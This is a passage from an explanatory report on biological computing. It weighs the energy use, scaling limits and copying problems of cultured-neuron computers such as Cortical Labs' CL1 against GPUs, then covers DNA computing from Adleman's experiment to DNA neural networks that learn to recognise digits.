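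Cortical Labs changes the fluid more often than that. Landymore, citing an interview in The Register, reports that staff replace it every 24 hours and keep the oxygen around the cells at 5%, about a quarter of the level in ordinary air. Preparing the machines for a new job takes around a week, because customers need different cell types and physical layouts. The company also has to replace the tubing every five to six months, Chong told Information Age. According to BroBible's *Biotech Company Building The First AI Data Centers*, he expects automation to take over the work with fluids and gases, which people now do daily.

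This would be a serious problem at large scale. If changing the fluid took five minutes per unit, the 430,000 units in the example above would need about 36,000 hours of labour every day, or 4,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Pumps could remove most of that labour, but someone would still have to supply the medium, keep it sterile and deal with failed pumps.

The cultures also wear out. Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1* gives their lifespan as up to six months, while Chong told Information Age that the company had kept cells alive for 500 days without trouble. If cultures last six months, a site with 120 units would need 240 new ones a year and have about 40 maturing at any time. If they last 500 days, it would need about 90 a year and have 14 maturing. Longer-lived cultures save a good deal of work, but each replacement still has to learn its task from the beginning.

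Customers who do not want to look after cells can rent remote access to a unit for $300 per week, according to Slashdot. At the same 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the unit's electricity would cost about 40 cents per week.

### Melbourne and Singapore

Cortical Labs opened what it calls a "Bio Data Centre" in Melbourne in March 2026, with 120 CL1 units that run its cloud service. At the measured median draw per unit, they use 2.7 kilowatts together, about as much as two H100s and their share of a data centre's other power use. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described the technology as years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips.

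The second site is a single rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore's medical school, which grows the cells. The data centre company DayOne provides capital and infrastructure. The partners showed the rack to guests on 6 August 2026, and NUS Medicine (2026) announced that the rack demonstrates "an alternative pathway to scale AI capacity with significantly lower power intensity." Stan points out that the announcement contains no energy figures.

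The 1,000 units in Singapore that news reports often mention are the upper limit of a possible expansion. When DayOne announced the partnership in March, it said the companies were "exploring" a phased expansion in one of its commercial facilities, subject to technical validation and regulatory approval. Chong told Information Age that he hoped the larger site would start to take shape around September. In mid-October, Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) still described one rack of 20 units.

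Even the full 1,000 units would contain only 0.2% as many neurons as a human brain and draw about 23 kilowatts. Singapore's current round of data centre permits offers at least 200 megawatts, nearly 9,000 times as much.

DayOne also said in March that the partners would start by benchmarking performance and efficiency, but they have not published a benchmark of useful work per joule. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* notes that nobody has publicly shown a CL1 rack doing the same commercial AI work as a rack of graphics processors. Without that comparison, a low power figure is not evidence of efficiency, because a rack may draw less power by doing less work.

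Researchers could compare a neuron computer with a silicon one by giving both the same task, measuring all the electricity each draws from the wall, and reporting joules per correct answer. This would avoid FLOP per watt, which Zhou and colleagues object to using for neurons. They had already run the cultures and a silicon program on one task and measured the CL1's electricity use, so they lacked only the program's energy use.

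Chong told Information Age that the CL1 is "not meant to replace traditional silicon" and sees openings for it in drones and robots that have to respond in real time. Min (2026) reports in *Can brain cells run computers?* that Brett Kagan concedes silicon is far better at fast, precise calculation. Aiming for drones and robots is more defensible than competing with ordinary data centres on every kind of work, but it fits poorly with the company's pitch of the technology to governments as an alternative to energy-intensive AI.

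### How far the overhead would have to fall

The companies' best reply to these figures is that overhead per neuron falls with scale. A heater, a pump and a computer need little more power for a million cells than for 200,000. Chong says in *Living computers* that a chip could carry an organoid with millions of neurons. Alysson Muotri, a stem cell researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Min that he saw no major advantage over silicon in flat networks but more potential in organoids, which are still experimental.

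If the equipment draws a fixed power P and each of N neurons uses a further amount c, then:

power per neuron = P/N + c

With P at 22.7 watts and c at the brain's 0.23 nanowatts, the first term makes up almost all of today's total. It does not have to fall to zero for neurons to compete, because a brain is 5 to 50 times as efficient as an H100 in a data centre, by the synaptic comparison made earlier. A culture could use 5 to 50 times as much power per neuron as a brain and still match the H100's efficiency if its neurons did as much useful work as a brain's, which is a generous assumption for cells with no brain structure.

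On those terms, power per neuron would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Starting from 800,000 neurons per unit, the factor would be 2,400 to 24,000. Either way, one unit would have to hold 2 billion to 24 billion neurons while its equipment drew no more power than it does now. An organoid of 2 million neurons would provide a tenfold reduction.

Adding more units does little to reduce the power used per neuron, because each unit has its own pump and electronics. TechSpot reports 850 to 1,000 watts for a full rack of 30, or 28 to 33 watts per unit, which is higher than the median Zhou and colleagues measured. The rack figure may be a maximum rather than an average, but it is not evidence of savings. Any large reduction has to come from putting far more tissue in each unit. Today's chip has about 60 usable electrodes, so even 2 billion neurons would mean more than 30 million per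 electrode.

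## What limits larger neural tissue

Today's units contain roughly 10<sup>5</sup> neurons. Growing them to the 2 billion or more estimated above, let alone the brain's 10<sup>11</sup>, raises several separate problems, and researchers have made much more progress on some than on others. The best understood problem is keeping the cells supplied with oxygen.

### How far oxygen can diffuse

Tissue in a dish has no blood supply, so oxygen reaches the inner cells only by diffusion, the random drift of molecules from places where they are plentiful to places where they are scarce. The cells along the way consume it. Imagine a ball of tissue with radius R in fluid with oxygen concentration C, where each unit of tissue volume consumes oxygen at a rate q. Once conditions are steady, the oxygen that enters any inner sphere of radius r has to equal what the cells inside it consume:

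4πr² × D × dc/dr = (4/3)πr³ × q

Here c is the oxygen concentration at distance r from the centre, and D measures how easily oxygen diffuses through tissue. The concentration therefore rises outwards with a slope of qr/3D, and the total difference between centre and surface is qR²/6D. The largest ball that diffusion can feed is the one in which the concentration just reaches zero at the centre:

R = √(6DC/q)

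Bonart, Srinivasula and colleagues (2026) give typical values in *Computational design of artificial supply networks for engineered human tissue*. D is 2×10<sup>−9</sup> square metres per second, and fluid in an ordinary incubator holds 0.2 moles of oxygen per cubic metre. With 200,000 cells per cubic millimetre, each consuming up to 10<sup>−16</sup> moles per second, q is 0.02 moles per cubic metre per second, so R is 0.35 mm. Cells suffer well before the oxygen runs out, and keeping the centre above the paper's threshold of 0.05 moles per cubic metre reduces R to 0.30 mm.

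These values are for liver cells, but the paper puts brain tissue in the same high-metabolism group. Calculating R from the brain's energy use gives a similar result. Burning glucose releases about 470 kilojoules per mole of oxygen, so a 20-watt brain of 1.35 kilograms consumes around 0.03 moles per cubic metre per second, which makes R about 0.23 mm.

At the usual oxygen level, the limit is a ball about 0.6 mm across, which holds about 23,000 cells. FinalSpark's organoids, at 0.5 mm across and 10,000 neurons, are already close to it. Saturating the fluid with pure oxygen raises its oxygen concentration fivefold, and Bonart and colleagues' model then allows a ball 1.3 mm across, with some 230,000 cells. But the maximum diameter grows only with the square root of the oxygen concentration, so a ball of 10<sup>11</sup> cells, about 10 cm across, would need fluid with about 20,000 times the usual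 oxygen.

Many organoids are larger than the formula allows because their centres are dead or inactive. *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids* (Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can reach 3 to 4 mm across, but that only cells within 0.2 to 0.4 mm of the surface get enough oxygen. A 4 mm organoid with a healthy outer layer 0.3 mm thick would contain about 2.6 million living cells, and doubling its diameter would only roughly quadruple that number.

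Vijakumaran and colleagues also cite a model in which a uniform ball of neurons can be at most 1.4 mm across. To reach that size, the cells would have to use about a fifth as much oxygen as Bonart and colleagues assume. Young cells may well do so, since they get much of their energy without oxygen, but mature neurons need more oxygen. Vijakumaran and colleagues also describe an experiment in which oxygen-starved organoids resumed producing new cells when oxygen returned, but did not recover the neurons they had lost.

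### Slices, blood vessels and artificial channels

One remedy is to keep the tissue thin. *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids* (Qian, 2026) describes organoids cut into slices half a millimetre thick and cut again every month to stop them thickening. The organoids kept producing neurons for at least 150 days. At the density used above, a half-millimetre sheet of 10<sup>11</sup> cells would cover one square metre. Diffusion therefore allows as many neurons as a brain has only if they are spread out, and signals would have to travel much further across a sheet than through a ball.

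Brains avoid the problem because blood carries over 30 times as much oxygen as culture fluid and capillaries are less than a few hundred micrometres apart. Several groups have added the cells that line blood vessels to organoids, where they form tubes. Qian argues that these tubes do little to feed the core, because many have blind ends, no pump drives fluid through them, and most are under 5 micrometres wide. Halving a tube's radius raises its resistance to flow sixteenfold, so very narrow tubes carry almost nothing. However, *Cerebral Organoids with Integrated Endothelial Networks Emulate the Neurovascular Unit* reports less cell death in the core, so the tubes may help somewhat without being a working blood supply.

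Transplantation into an animal works best, because the host's vessels grow into the tissue and its heart pumps blood through them. Farahany and Seth (2026), in *Xenocortical mice*, discuss a Stanford experiment on mice bred to lack about 98% of their cortex and hippocampus. Researchers implanted human cortical organoids in the mice a few days after birth. Three months later, in the seven animals measured, human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortex by volume. This shows how much tissue a blood supply can support, but the method is not a way to manufacture computers, because each graft needs its own living host and cannot outgrow the skull.

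Song, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Vascularised Brain Organoids*, rate transplantation "very low" for scalability and simply adding vessel cells "high", but by scalability they mean the ability to make many organoids, not large ones. For large tissue, artificial channels look more promising. Bonart and colleagues simulated a grid of channels 0.1 mm wide and 0.5 mm apart, and found it could keep dense tissue above the oxygen threshold. A grid for 10<sup>11</sup> cells would need about 6 kilometres of channel and 4 litres of ordinary culture fluid per minute. In the simulation, blocking one channel segment starved part of the nearby tissue, and air bubbles often cause such blockages in small devices.

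Researchers have pumped fluid through branching channels in centimetre-sized blocks of gel with other kinds of tissue, according to Qian, but nobody has built such a system for neurons. A cubic centimetre of dense neural tissue would hold about 200 million cells, roughly the number in a thousand CL1s. Work on brain organoids is at a much smaller scale. *Multiscale 3D microfluidic platform for intraorganoid delivery* describes flexible, thread-like channels that become embedded in an organoid as it grows and reduce cell death nearby. *Application and prospects of organoid-on-a-chip in research on the intestinal mucosal barrier* mentions a perfused model that kept brain organoids alive for more than 40 days.

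Qian's main reservation is that brain tissue organises itself as it grows, and even soft channels can distort the result. This matters a great deal for studying development but perhaps less for computing, where the tissue need not resemble a fetal brain. Oxygen is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome, because both brains and gels show that supplying it to large tissue is physically possible.

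### Too few electrodes

A CL1 has about 60 usable electrodes for 200,000 neurons. Smirnova and colleagues put the number of synapses in a brain at 125 trillion, or about 1,450 per neuron. If cultured neurons had as many, each electrode would correspond to nearly 5 million synapses.

Denser chips already exist. MaxWell Biosystems' MaxOne has 26,400 electrodes in about 8 square millimetres, though it can record from only 1,024 at a time and stimulate through only 32. Electrodes can also go inside the tissue. A Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle designed for living brains, records 384 channels along a one-centimetre shank. Smirnova and colleagues propose wrapping organoids in flexible shells of electrodes, which would reach the whole surface but not the interior.

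Researchers can observe far more neurons with microscopes. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly after they fire. Light beads microscopy, developed at Rockefeller University, has recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way. It takes only about two images per second, which is too slow to time individual pulses. Tissue also scatters light strongly, so researchers can rarely image deeper than a millimetre with such methods. They can also use light to trigger neurons that carry light-sensitive proteins, but they can target only tens or hundreds of cells at once.

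| Method | Channels | Neurons per channel in a culture of 200,000 | Neurons per channel in a tissue of 10<sup>11</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1 | About 60 | 3,300 | 1.7 billion |
| Neuropixels probe | 384 | 520 | 260 million |
| MaxOne | 1,024 | 195 | 98 million |
| Light beads microscopy | About 1 million | Less than 1 | 100,000 |

Electrodes on the surface of a larger tissue would reach a smaller share of its neurons, because surface area grows more slowly than volume. A 10 cm ball covered with electrodes as densely packed as MaxOne's would have 100 million electrodes, or one for every thousand neurons. But an electrode can distinguish individual neurons only within about a tenth of a millimetre, and only 0.6% of the cells would be that close to the surface. Bonart and colleagues suggest building sensors into the walls of the supply channels. Placing one electrode on every half-millimetre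 of channel in the grid described above would give 12 million electrodes, or one for about every 8,000 neurons.

Supporters can reply that a computer does not need to reach every neuron, since people see well with two optic nerves of only about a million fibres each. That is reasonable for brains, where the neurons behind the nerve are already usefully arranged and able to learn. In tissue that lacks these features, the experimenter has to supply them using only the electrodes.

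### More tissue is not a larger brain

The human brain contains about 850,000 kilometres of axons and dendrites, the fibres that send and receive signals, or about a centimetre per neuron, according to Smirnova and colleagues. Many of these fibres run between specialised regions, along routes laid down as the brain develops. A ball of cortical cells grown to the same size would lack this organisation.

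Organoids form some structure on their own, but they stop developing early. Vijakumaran and colleagues report that organoids rarely develop past the equivalent of the early second trimester of pregnancy. They have many of the deep-layer neurons that form first but lack the more complex upper layers that form later. Oxygen shortage causes part of this immaturity, so better perfusion might also improve structure. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) still lists immaturity as a key limitation, although researchers can now add immune cells, support cells and inhibitory neurons.

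A blood supply alone does not seem to be enough for neural tissue to mature, based on the mice with human cortex. Their grafts connected to the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, and the mice could remember which parts of a maze they had just visited, which mice without a cortex could not do. But waves of activity swept across the whole graft, much as they do in fetal tissue. Farahany and Seth compare this to "an orchestra tuning up, rather than performing a symphony." The grafts also lacked mature layers and the inhibitory neurons that a cortex needs to regulate its activity. They were only about six months old, though, and might have developed further.

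Those grafts were at least connected to eyes, ears and whiskers. A young brain refines its connections by using them, and synapses that contribute little tend to disappear. An organoid gets no such experience unless somebody supplies it through the electrodes, for months, in a form the tissue can use. Nobody knows what that input should be for tissue meant to do office work rather than control a body.

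The best current remedy is to join organoids that represent different brain regions. Fused organoids, called assembloids, can reproduce some simple circuits. Other organoids stay separate and exchange signals through axons that grow along narrow channels. *Microfluidic engineering for organoid formation, cultivation, and sensing* reports networks of three or four organoids, which take weeks to mature. These networks usually lack continuous perfusion, the pruning of unused synapses, and myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals. If each organoid has 2.6 million living cells, reaching 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would take about 38,000 organoids. Someone would also have to work out which organoids to connect, whereas the brain's wiring evolved by trial and error.

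### Variation and drift

Two organoids grown from the same stem cells under the same conditions can differ in size, structure and function, according to *Human Brain Organoids-on-Chip*. Chance affects which kind of cell each stem cell becomes, and small differences grow as the tissue organises itself. Some organoids contain cysts or patches of tissue that do not belong in a brain. A company building computers from organoids would have to test each one and adjust the software to suit it.

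Qian describes a method that starts each organoid from a single rosette, a cluster of early brain cells, where older methods allow dozens to form. These smaller organoids are more alike and better supplied with oxygen, but their tissue was at most 0.3 to 0.4 mm thick, so for now there is a trade-off between uniformity and size.

Each tissue also changes over time. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* notes that growth usually levels off after several months, though Cottier reports in *'Mini brains' kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* that some organoids have survived for years. To be useful in a computer, tissue must retain its training as well as survive. Aging changes the tissue's state after training, and the pole-balancing organoids lost their skill in 45 minutes even though they remained healthy.

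### Training without gradients

Developers train an artificial network by repeatedly changing every weight w to a slightly better value:

w′ = w − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the network's error, and ∂L/∂w, the gradient, is the rate at which the error changes as the weight, w, increases. The step size, η, keeps each change small. To use this formula, a developer must know the weight, calculate its gradient and write the new value. Nobody can do any of these three things across a whole network of living synapses.

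In principle, an experimenter could estimate gradients without knowing how the tissue works, by strengthening one synapse a little, running the task again and seeing whether the score improved. A CL1 culture with brain-like connections would have 290 million synapses. At six seconds per trial, measuring each one once, for a single round of changes, would take 55 years, and the tissue would change in the meantime. Varying many synapses together would need fewer trials but give noisier estimates.

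Fischer and colleagues describe another approach for physical systems, which is to train an accurate simulation of the device and then transfer the settings to the real one. They warn that the simulation usually needs calibrating to each device. For neurons, the transfer is the larger problem because there is no way to write the settings in. Researchers must therefore train only the readout, search for good stimulation settings by trial and error, or rely on the tissue's own learning, as the experiments described earlier did.

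Brains learn without anyone calculating gradients for them, so gradient calculation is not the only route to intelligence. If neuroscientists worked out how a brain decides which synapses to change, engineers might be able to trigger the same process in a dish. They would then no longer need to reach every synapse, but the trained tissue would still be just as hard to copy.

### Trained tissue cannot be copied

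Saving an AI model means writing its weights to a file. The equivalent for a culture would be a record of every connection and its strength. The closest thing available is a wiring map, which researchers make by cutting preserved tissue into very thin slices and photographing them with electron microscopes. In 2025, after years of work, a consortium published such a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The process destroys the tissue and gives only a rough estimate of each synapse's strength, and nobody could build a second culture from the map. Freezing a trained culture would preserve the original if its connections survived thawing, but it would not produce another.

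An AI model can be trained once and then copied, so a $100 million training run costs $100 per copy if there are a million copies. Each of a million cultures would need its own training. At Cortical Labs' rental price of $300 a week, even one week of training would cost $300 million in total. Each culture could make 50,000 to 100,000 moves in the grid game in that week. The cultures would die perhaps six months later, and their owner would then have to pay to train new ones.

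Copying also makes large-scale training possible. Grok 4's training run would have taken a single H100 about 8,000 years at full speed. Developers finish such runs in months by giving many chips the same weights and different examples, then combining the weight changes each chip computes. Two cultures have no matching weights to combine, so each can learn only from its own experience. Even a culture that survived for 500 days could make at most about 7 million moves in the grid game.

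A developer can test one copy of a model at length, expect the others to behave alike, and fix a fault in all of them with one correction. With living tissue, a good test result applies only to the culture tested, and only until that culture changes.

Trained human workers, such as surgeons, can't be copied either, but training them is still worthwhile because people pass on much of what they know through language, and a surgeon may work for 30 years after qualifying. A neural culture has neither advantage. Biology faithfully copies only the genome, which gives a newborn animal many of its abilities without any training. A genome that made neurons grow into a network already suited to a chosen task would solve the copying problem, but nobody knows how to write one.

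### Slow neurons and fast chips

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second, and most fire far less often. An H100 runs at about 1.7 billion cycles per second. Whether this matters depends on the shape of the problem. Suppose a task takes W operations in total, S of which have to happen one after another. If each operation takes a time τ and the machine can do P of them at once, then:

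time ≥ the larger of Wτ/P and Sτ

More neurons increase P, which shrinks only the first quantity. Parallelism makes up for slow parts when many steps can run at once and few must run in sequence, as in recognising a face, which people do in a fraction of a second. If a neuron needs about 10 milliseconds to collect its inputs and respond, that leaves time for only a few dozen steps in a row, with a huge number of neurons active at each. Controlling a limb is similar, since limbs take tenths of a second to move.

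Raw clock speeds exaggerate how much slower neurons would be than chips at running AI, because a chip spends many cycles on each useful step. A language model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens per second completes 10,000 layers per second. Neurons that take 10 milliseconds per layer would complete 100 per second, which makes them about a hundred times slower, rather than the ten million times that clock speeds suggest. No amount of extra tissue would close this gap, because the layers must run one after another.

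For wide problems, the comparison depends on the number of neurons. At the brain's average of 0.7 pulses per second, a culture of 200,000 neurons with brain-like connections would perform about 200 million synaptic operations per second. An H100 can do 5 million times as many multiplications in the same time. A whole brain reaches 7% to 70% of the chip's peak, although one synaptic operation may be worth more than one multiplication. Chips can also work in parallel, and a data centre has thousands of them.

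Signals also take longer to cross larger tissue. They travel at about one metre per second or less along thin axons without myelin, so crossing a 10 cm ball of tissue would take at least a tenth of a second. In the mice with human cortex, waves of activity already took about that long to cross a graft the size of a mouse's cortex. Smirnova and colleagues report that organoids can grow some myelin, which in a mature nerve can raise the speed to tens of metres per second. Without myelin, a larger tissue could do more at once, but its distant parts would take longer to exchange signals.

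## Computing with DNA and protein molecules

DNA computing avoids the problems of oxygen supply, maturation and drift that limit living tissue. A small tube of solution can hold more than 10<sup>14</sup> strands of DNA, which react at the same time and need no feeding. The first DNA computer used this many strands to test every possible answer to a problem at once. Later designs use the amounts of different strands to represent the values in a small neural network.

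### Adleman's experiment

In *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems*, Adleman (1994) looked for a route through a map of seven points joined by one-way connections. The route had to start at point 0, end at point 6 and visit every other point exactly once. Mathematicians call such a route a Hamiltonian path, and every known method of finding one can take exponentially longer as the map grows.

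A DNA strand is a chain of four kinds of base, A, C, G and T. A pairs with T and C with G, so each strand sticks to a strand with the complementary sequence. Adleman gave each vertex a random sequence of 20 bases. The strand for each edge consisted of the second half of its start vertex's sequence, followed by the first half of its end vertex's sequence. Strands complementary to the vertex sequences held the end of one edge strand against the start of the next.

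The computation had five steps:

1. Adleman mixed the splints with about 3×10<sup>13</sup> copies of each edge strand and an enzyme that joins neighbouring strands, a reaction called ligation. This produced long molecules that each spelled out a random route.
2. A copying reaction, PCR, multiplied only the routes that began at vertex 0 and ended at vertex 6.
3. A gel separated the molecules by length. Adleman kept those with 140 base pairs, the length of a route through seven vertices.
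4. Magnetic beads carrying the complement of vertex 1 pulled out the routes that included it. Adleman repeated this for vertices 2 to 5.
5. Some DNA remained, so a route existed. Further copying reactions revealed the order of its vertices.

The work took about seven days, including a full day for the step that used magnetic beads. The experiment showed that molecules could carry out such a search, although anyone can find this route by looking at the map.

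*Neural networks consisting of DNA* (te Vrugt, 2025) puts the experiment's speed at 100 teraflops, or 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. This seems to mistake a total for a rate, because Adleman estimated about 10<sup>14</sup> ligations altogether. Spread over seven days, that is about 170 million per second, or about a twelve-millionth of an H100's top speed. Adleman expected that a larger reaction with 10<sup>20</sup> ligations would be more than a thousand times faster than the supercomputers of 1994 during the ligation step. That would be at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100 today.

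### Why larger searches need impossible amounts of DNA

The number of laboratory steps in Adleman's method grows in proportion to the number of vertices, but the amount of DNA grows exponentially. In 1995 the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated that a map with 200 vertices would need DNA weighing more than the Earth.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Adleman's map had about two edges leaving each vertex. With two choices at every vertex, a map of n vertices has roughly 2<sup>n</sup> routes, and the tube needs at least one molecule for each. Twenty base pairs weigh about 2.2×10<sup>−23</sup> kilograms, so:

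mass = 2<sup>n</sup> × n × 2.2×10<sup>−23</sup> kilograms

| Vertices | Possible routes | Least mass of DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 2×10<sup>−20</sup> kilograms |
| 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.2 milligrams |
| 70 | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.8 kilograms |
| 100 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 2.8 million tonnes |
| 150 | 10<sup>45</sup> | Four fifths of the Earth |
| 200 | 10<sup>60</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> Earths |

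The exact masses depend on how many edges leave each vertex and how compactly the sequences encode them. But more efficient chemistry helps very little. A method that used a million times less DNA per route could handle only 20 more vertices, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million.

Adleman called his method naive and expected better ones to extend its reach. In 2002 his group used DNA to solve a logic problem with 20 yes-or-no variables, which has about a million candidate answers. A conventional computer can check that many in well under a second, and good software avoids checking most of them. By 2006 the program Concorde had found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a circuit board, a closely related problem, by ruling out huge groups of routes at once. *Nano scale instance-based learning using non-specific hybridization of DNA sequences* reports that such searches needed exponential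 amounts of DNA, which frustrated research, and that the field later turned to strand displacement.

### Protein motors in etched channels

Proteins can run the same kind of search. In cells, motor proteins carry loads along thin protein filaments. If engineers fix the motors to a surface instead, the motors push the filaments across it. In 2016 Dan Nicolau and colleagues used this motion to find every total that can be made from 2, 5 and 9, using each number at most once.

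Researchers etched a network of channels into a chip. At some junctions, a filament either went straight, which left out the next number, or turned diagonally, which added it. Other junctions kept each filament on its course. Each filament's exit corresponded to its total, so after enough filaments had passed through, the exits that many filaments reached marked the possible totals: 0, 2, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14 and 16.

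The team argued that the motors used far less energy per operation than electronic computers. But each extra number doubles the number of routes, so adding just ten numbers cancels a thousandfold saving in energy per operation. A set of 100 numbers has 1.3×10<sup>30</sup> routes, and sending one two-micrometre filament down each would take about 64 million tonnes of the protein actin. Reusing a smaller stock of filaments would make the time grow exponentially instead of the mass.

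A conventional program can solve the problem with much less work by taking the numbers one at a time and recording which totals are possible so far. For 2, 5 and 9, this takes a table with three rows of 17 entries. Many routes pass through the same junction, and the program deals with each junction only once, while the filaments have to travel every route separately.

### How one strand-displacement gate works

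Modern DNA circuits use strand displacement to turn one chosen strand into another, rather than searching through random combinations. Te Vrugt explains a single gate of this kind.

The gate starts as two strands bound together. The lower strand has a long section of 15 bases with a short section of 5 bases, called a toehold, at each end. The upper strand, the output, covers the long section and one toehold, leaving the other toehold free.

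An input strand carries sequences that match the free toehold and the long section. It attaches to the toehold first. Its bases then compete with those of the output strand for the same partners, and the boundary between the two strands moves back and forth at random, one base at a time. When the input has covered the whole long section, only five base pairs still hold the output, and it drifts away. The released output also has a toehold sequence, so it can act as the input to another gate.

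A gate like this would use up one input strand for every output. To prevent that, chemists add a third kind of strand, called fuel, which pushes the input off the gate so that the input can open another gate. With enough fuel, a few input strands can release many outputs.

Reaction speed rises exponentially with toehold length. Designers use this to make some reactions finish before others, because all the molecules are mixed in one tube and there is no clock to set the order.

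### Weights, sums and thresholds as chemistry

To build a neural network from such gates, chemists need reactions that multiply, add and compare. Cherry (2024), in *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks*, describes a network that compares an input pattern with several stored patterns, or memories, and picks the most similar. If x<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a black pixel and 0 for a white one, the score of memory j is:

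s<sub>j</sub> = w<sub>1j</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2j</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>nj</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

The weight w<sub>ij</sub> is how strongly pixel i counts towards memory j. In the simplest case it is 1 if the pixel is black in the memory and 0 if not. Cherry's example stores the letters L and T on a three-by-three pixel grid. An L with one corner missing shares four black pixels with the stored L and two with the stored T, so L wins.

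Each part of this calculation has a chemical equivalent:

- **Input:** Each pixel has its own kind of DNA strand. The chemist adds the strand if the pixel is black and leaves it out if it is white.
- **Multiplication:** Each weight is a type of gate, and its concentration sets the weight's value. If the matching input strand is present, fuel keeps it working until it has opened all the gates of that type. If the strand is absent, none open.
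- **Addition:** Further gates convert all the products for one memory into the same kind of strand, and its concentration is the score.
- **Comparison:** A molecule called an annihilator captures one strand from each of two competing scores and puts both out of action. Scores of 80 and 50 units would leave 30 units of the winner.
- **Output:** The surviving strands open another set of gates, which brings the signal up to a standard level and makes a dye glow.

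Annihilation has to finish before the output step has gone far, or both memories would produce a signal. Cherry made the annihilator's toeholds seven bases long instead of five, which speeds up that reaction about a hundredfold. When two memories match the input almost equally well, picking the better match is still difficult, because some of the weaker match's strands reach the output gates before an annihilator binds them.

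Other DNA networks use a fixed threshold. A threshold molecule with a long toehold absorbs a set amount, t, of the signal strand. If the amount of signal, s, exceeds t, the excess, s − t, goes on to the next gate; otherwise almost nothing does. A four-neuron network from 2011, built from 112 strands according to Foresight Institute's *A four artificial neuron network from 112 DNA strands*, needed extra molecules to represent negative values because concentrations cannot fall below zero. The contest between memories needs only positive weights, which let the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) build much larger networks.

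### Reading digits with weights from a computer

In 2018 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian at Caltech built networks that recognised handwritten digits. They took the digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images for testing software, and reduced each to a ten-by-ten grid with 20 black pixels. A conventional computer averaged 100 examples of each digit and kept the 20 most common pixels. Cherry and Qian then mixed the weight molecules in the proportions the computer had calculated.

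The first network distinguished sixes from sevens. It had 184 kinds of molecule, and each test used 104 of them. It classified all 36 test patterns correctly, including some with 30 of their 100 pixels different from the stored digit. A larger network recognised the digits 1 to 9. To avoid building an annihilator for every pair of digits, Cherry and Qian sorted the nine digits into three groups in two different ways, so that a pair of winning groups identified each digit. This network had 305 kinds of molecule, used 225 in each test, and classified all 99 test patterns correctly. It took 24 hours or longer to produce its output.

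Cherry and Qian chose the test patterns from those that their model predicted the circuit could handle with a margin of at least 15%, so the perfect scores do not mean that the networks could read any handwriting. For sixes and sevens, 90% of the images met this condition. For nine digits, only about 23% did, because the network could classify only 47% of images even in theory, and 48% of those had enough margin. Ordinary software correctly reads over 99% of the original MNIST images. The tests do show that the chemistry followed the model, which is a considerable achievement with 225 kinds of molecule in one tube.

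The network also has no information about where the pixels are. The strands float freely, so a digit drawn one column to the left is represented by a different set of strands. *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* mentions a later DNA network that sorts 144-bit inputs into 32 categories and is of a type designed to use spatial patterns.

### Learning from examples in the tube

In September 2025 Cherry and Lulu Qian reported in *Nature* a network that learned its weights from molecular examples, without a computer to calculate them. According to Caltech, the network uses over a thousand types of DNA strand. It needs so many partly because the weights it will use aren't known in advance. Two 100-pixel memories have 200 possible weights, and all of them must be present in inactive form before training, along with the molecules that can activate them.

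*DNA Circuits That Learn* (Huang and Noh, 2025) describes the training procedure. The researchers add the strands for an example pattern together with a label that identifies the digit. Together, these release activator strands, which build up over more examples and switch on the corresponding weights. Pixels that often appear in a given digit end up with more activator, so the network stores something close to an average of each digit's examples. It then compares a test pattern with these averages in the same way the 2018 version did.

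The DNA network only accumulates examples and, unlike most AI models in training, does not correct its mistakes. This is the same averaging that a computer did in 2018. The advance is that the DNA network now does it itself, though the learning is no more powerful.

The network learned two digits at a time, such as 0 and 1 or 6 and 7. Its accuracy ranged from 53% to 81%, depending on the digit. A network that always answers would get 50% by guessing between two digits, so 53% is barely better than chance. The stored memories lasted at least several days, or months if frozen.

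*Supervised learning in DNA neural networks*, a conference abstract by Lulu Qian (2025), adds that the same set of molecules can learn different sets of patterns. Each set of patterns needs a fresh tube, because a tube works only once. Huang and Noh call the network "retrainable" but also describe current circuits as "use-once". The two descriptions are consistent if retraining means starting again with a new tube of the same mixture.

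DNA has one advantage over neural tissue here. A chemist could in principle train one large batch and divide it into thousands of drops, each with the same concentrations and therefore the same memories. Each drop could then classify one pattern. No comparable method exists for copying a trained neural culture.

Designing such a network is slow, however. The project took seven years, and the team discarded its first design after three years because fixing one unwanted reaction kept causing another. Adding patterns makes this problem worse, since every new strand can react with the ones already there. A language model with 10 billion parameters would need 10 billion kinds of weight molecule if built in the same way.

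### Operations per second

The nine-digit network of 2018 has 120 weights. Recognising a digit takes 120 multiplications, 114 additions and 6 comparisons, or 240 operations. Over 24 hours, that is one operation every six minutes. An H100 at top speed performs about 7×10<sup>17</sup> operations in six minutes.

Counting molecules gives a much higher figure. Each tube contained about 7×10<sup>13</sup> weight molecules, so if all of them reacted in a day, there would be nearly 800 million reactions per second. But these reactions are not separate computations, because each weight is a single number represented, on average, by more than 500 billion identical molecules.

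Running many tubes in parallel would increase the total computation, but a laboratory would need 7×10<sup>17</sup> tubes of 0.16 millilitres each to match one H100. The tubes would hold 115 cubic kilometres of solution, more than Lake Geneva holds, and the laboratory would have to replace all of it every day. With one-nanolitre droplets, the volume would fall to about 700,000 cubic metres.

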